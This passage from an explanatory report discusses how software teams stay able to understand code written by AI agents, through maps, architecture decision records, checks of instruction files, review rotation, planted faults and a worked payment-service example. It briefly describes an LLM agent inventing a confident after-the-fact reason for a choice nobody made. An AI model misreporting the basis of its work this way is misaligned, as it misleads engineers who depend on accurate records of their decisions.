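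Some kinds of effort, such as retyping the AI's code, didn't seem to help. Students who had to do this took much longer and found it tedious, and the researchers count it among the less effective techniques. Retyping didn't seem to help in Shen and Tamkin's experiment either. One practitioner in the review nevertheless recommends typing out an agent's suggestions to build "muscle memory".

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces a similar problem, as it expects AI use to lead to submissions whose authors can't explain them. For 2027, it requires a 20- to 30-minute video talk with every paper. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but one of them must present it and be visible. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor.

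STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* calls these rules experiments. It is too early to know whether they help, because authors had until 16 November 2026 to submit their videos. The organisers worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions, but nobody can ask questions during a recording, and an author could rehearse an AI-written script. A software team can avoid this by having a colleague ask the questions in person.

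A half-hour explanation adds little to the work of a research paper but a lot to the work of a pull request. A team that merged 40 pull requests a day and spent 25 minutes explaining each would spend almost 17 hours a day on explanations. A team that wants good explanations therefore has to ask for them only where they matter most.

### Maps and other explanations

A diagram can show how a change fits into the whole system. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) placed a live map of the program next to a coding agent. Each box describes what one part of the program does, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. When the agent changes a part, its box stays highlighted until the developer's next request. If the "price history" box were highlighted while the agent was building a wish list, the engineer might ask why the agent had changed that part.

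Sixteen developers used the same agent to make three changes to a project, eight with the map and eight without it. Everyone finished, and the two groups scored similarly on the main comprehension test. Those with the map showed a better grasp of how the parts relate, which matters a lot for design, but found the work more mentally demanding. They also trusted the agent less. Because each group had only eight people, these differences are promising at most.

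An LLM draws the map and aims for no more than eight boxes, so it could put the nightly program inside a box called "wish list", where nobody would notice it. The simpler aids that Willison describes could hide details in the same way. For example, an engineer can ask the LLM for a technical plan for itself and an entertaining essay for the engineer. Willison also had an AI turn a new feature into a comic strip, but didn't think it was good enough to publish. These aids take little time to make, but nobody has tested whether engineers understand more after reading them.

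### Writing down the reasons

An architecture decision record (ADR) about using the mail company might take an engineer 20 minutes to write. It would state that the shop sends customers' addresses to another business and explain why the team decided against sending the emails itself. The writer has to think of at least one alternative, and a newcomer can learn the reasons after everyone involved has left. But ADRs go out of date, and full documentation was not enough for Naur's group B.

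An agent could write the ADR in seconds. Suppose it writes that the shop chose the mail company for its reliability and easy setup. The argument may be sound, but nobody at the shop made it, compared the company with another or asked whether customers would mind. The agent may not have compared any companies either, because an LLM can produce a plausible reason for a choice after the fact. Two years later, an engineer reading the ADR could assume that the shop had compared companies and keep this one, whereas without the ADR the engineer would at least know that the question was open.

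One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues thinks a confident reason an AI invented is worse than an admission that it doesn't know. A team can still use AI to draft its architecture decision records (ADRs) if someone checks each reason and deletes any that played no part in the decision. If the agent picked the mail company by itself, the most useful ADR may be one line: "The agent chose this company, and nobody compared it with others."

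Teams also write architecture down for their agents. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave six LLMs the same architecture in five formats, including plain prose and diagrams with architecture decision records. For each of the two strongest models, the average score of the resulting code differed by less than one point out of ten between formats. A team with a strong model can therefore use whichever format its engineers find easiest to read. However, the experiment scored only the agents' code, not engineers' understanding, and engineers learn from the document only if they read it.

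### Checking the code against the decisions

A written description of a system's architecture is useful only if it is accurate. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (November 2026), Ghimire and Damian checked the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 3,346 public projects. Agents usually treat these files as correct.

The files were reliable about where things are, with only about 2% of their 41,090 mentions of folders and files wrong. When a move or deletion made a mention out of date, developers or their agents corrected or removed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same change.

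Rules about structure were less reliable. Ghimire and Damian could check 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries. Existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The true share is probably higher. The researchers examined 40 apparently intact rules by hand and found 5 broken ones that the checking program had missed.

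Some of these rules described the architecture a team wanted rather than the one it had. One team told its agents not to use a library it was removing, but the code still imported that library in 132 places. A new colleague would ask about the contradiction, whereas an agent has to reconcile the rule with the code. The team could fix this by listing the existing exceptions and marking the rule as a goal.

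An automatic test can enforce a rule like this, but someone has to write and maintain the test. Such tests could check only about half of the sentences that contained structural rules. People can also ignore the results. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the violations four months after a tool found them, and architects often changed the description of the architecture instead of the code.

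LLMs can check decisions that are too vague for such a test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (February 2026), Su, Bakhtin and colleagues collected 980 ADRs from 109 projects. They gave an LLM each decision with the five pieces of code that looked most relevant and asked whether the code followed the decision. Three other LLMs then judged the answer.

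Human experts assessed a sample of 305 decisions and agreed with the best LLM on 91% of them. That LLM found 88% of the decisions that the code didn't follow, but recognised only 69% of those that nobody could judge from code alone, such as rules about how the team works. The LLMs made most of their mistakes on broad principles and decisions about how the system is deployed. The experts reviewed the LLMs' answers instead of working out their own, so they may have accepted some wrong ones.

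These LLMs were small, and current ones would probably do better. But even a perfect checker could not find violations of a decision that nobody had recorded. Accurate documents and passing checks also don't show that the team understands its system, because one person may have written the instruction file, perhaps with an agent's help.

### What a team can organise

The remaining proposals change who checks the work and how often.

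| Practice | Intended effect | Cost | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper review where mistakes cost more | Engineers save their attention for payments, logins and deletions | Time to agree on the categories | A risky change looks minor, as the price history did |
| Reviewer rotation | Several people know each part, and nobody approves one agent's work all year | Slower reviews by people new to the part | Everyone knows a little and nobody knows enough |
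| Audits of long approval runs | A second person checks work that the first may have skimmed | Repeated reviews | Reviewers make a trivial objection to break the run |
| Planted faults | The team measures how many faults its reviewers find | Work to create, track and remove the faults | Reviewers learn to spot only the planted kind, or one goes live |
| Scheduled work without AI | Engineers practise skills they would otherwise lose | Slower work on those days | Engineers choose easy tasks |

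Yu and colleagues suggested rotation and audits after finding that reviewers approved more of agents' work over time, but they tested neither. Rotation may make reviews worse for a while, because people find fewer faults in code they don't know. For example, a team that moves its payments specialist to the search page may get worse reviews of both. It could avoid this by having the specialist and their replacement review payments together for the first few weeks.

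A long run of approvals doesn't prove a reviewer is careless. If 95% of an agent's pull requests are sound, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row (0.95²⁰). An auditor therefore has to reread some of the approved changes before criticising the reviewer.

Planting faults for reviewers to find measures how many they catch, which an approval alone can't show. Airports use the same method when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The lamp shop's earlier cost calculation depended on whether a reviewer finds 60% or 25% of serious faults, and the shop could use planted faults to estimate that rate instead of guessing. A precise estimate would take time, though, because it needs many planted faults. If reviewers found 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

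Planted faults can also annoy people. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested one technique that put errors into the AI's code for students to find. Those students reported more frustration than students who received the code without errors (73 out of 100, compared with 47), and several found the errors confusing. Professionals who don't know which changes contain a planted fault may also feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. Using the results to judge the review process rather than individuals would probably help.

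Most of the evidence for scheduling work without AI comes from pilots. One day a month without AI would take up about 5% of an engineer's working time. It would make sense to spend that day comparing designs or tracing a fault rather than typing code, which is probably an easier skill to keep. No one knows whether one day a month is enough to maintain these skills.

A team can also check its understanding directly. One practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues recommends that every three months, a team list the AI-written files that change most often and test whether two engineers can explain each one. This takes only a few hours, and it would have revealed that nobody at the lamp shop knew about the nightly program.

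### Replacing the payment service

Suppose the lamp shop lets an agent replace its ageing payment service, the program that charges cards and sends refunds. The new service will have about 9,000 lines, which would take more than 22 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. The team decides that nobody has to read all of it or be able to explain how it lays out a receipt. But because a mistake could cost customers money, two engineers must be able to explain every way money can move, what happens if a payment fails halfway, who receives customers' data, and how to return to the old service.

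Before the agent starts, the payments specialist spends a morning listing what could go wrong and what the service should do in each case. The agent then delivers charging, refunds and record-keeping as separate changes, and the specialist writes the architecture decision record (ADR). Being involved from the beginning is closer to responsible charge than reviewing the finished program would be. An automatic test rejects any code that changes customers' balances from outside the service.

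A colleague who hasn't directed the agent then asks questions based on the four tests of understanding. The specialist answers without AI.

| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Predict | The card company charges a customer $80, but its reply never arrives. What happens when the service tries again? |
| Explain | Why does the service record a refund before sending it? |
| Find a fault | Today's payments don't match the bank's total. Where would you look first? |
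| Make a change | The shop wants to sell gift cards. What would you change, and what might that break? |

The specialist confidently answers the first question, saying that the customer pays only once because each payment has a reference number and the card company ignores a repeat with the same number. The two engineers check this on a test copy by cutting the connection just after a charge. The customer pays twice, because the agent's code creates a new reference number for every attempt. The code had passed its tests because the simulated card company always replied.

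The team decides that engineers must test their predictions wherever they can, because a colleague who only listened to the specialist's answer would have accepted it. *Epistemological Debt* similarly recommends stating a change's effects before release if a failure could spread widely.

If the questions, the tests and the morning of planning take each of the two engineers three days, they cost the shop $2,880 at $60 an hour. If the shop takes 500 payments a day and one reply in 200 gets lost, the fault would have charged 35 customers twice in two weeks, and the shop would have had to find them, refund them and apologise. Three days each is reasonable for payments but would be hard to justify for a wish list.

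The second engineer has to answer the same questions, in case the specialist leaves. Both answer them again after six months, when they may have forgotten much of the design. The team also agrees in advance that a wrong or missing answer will delay the release. Otherwise, somebody would probably accept "the tests pass" as an explanation when a launch date is near.
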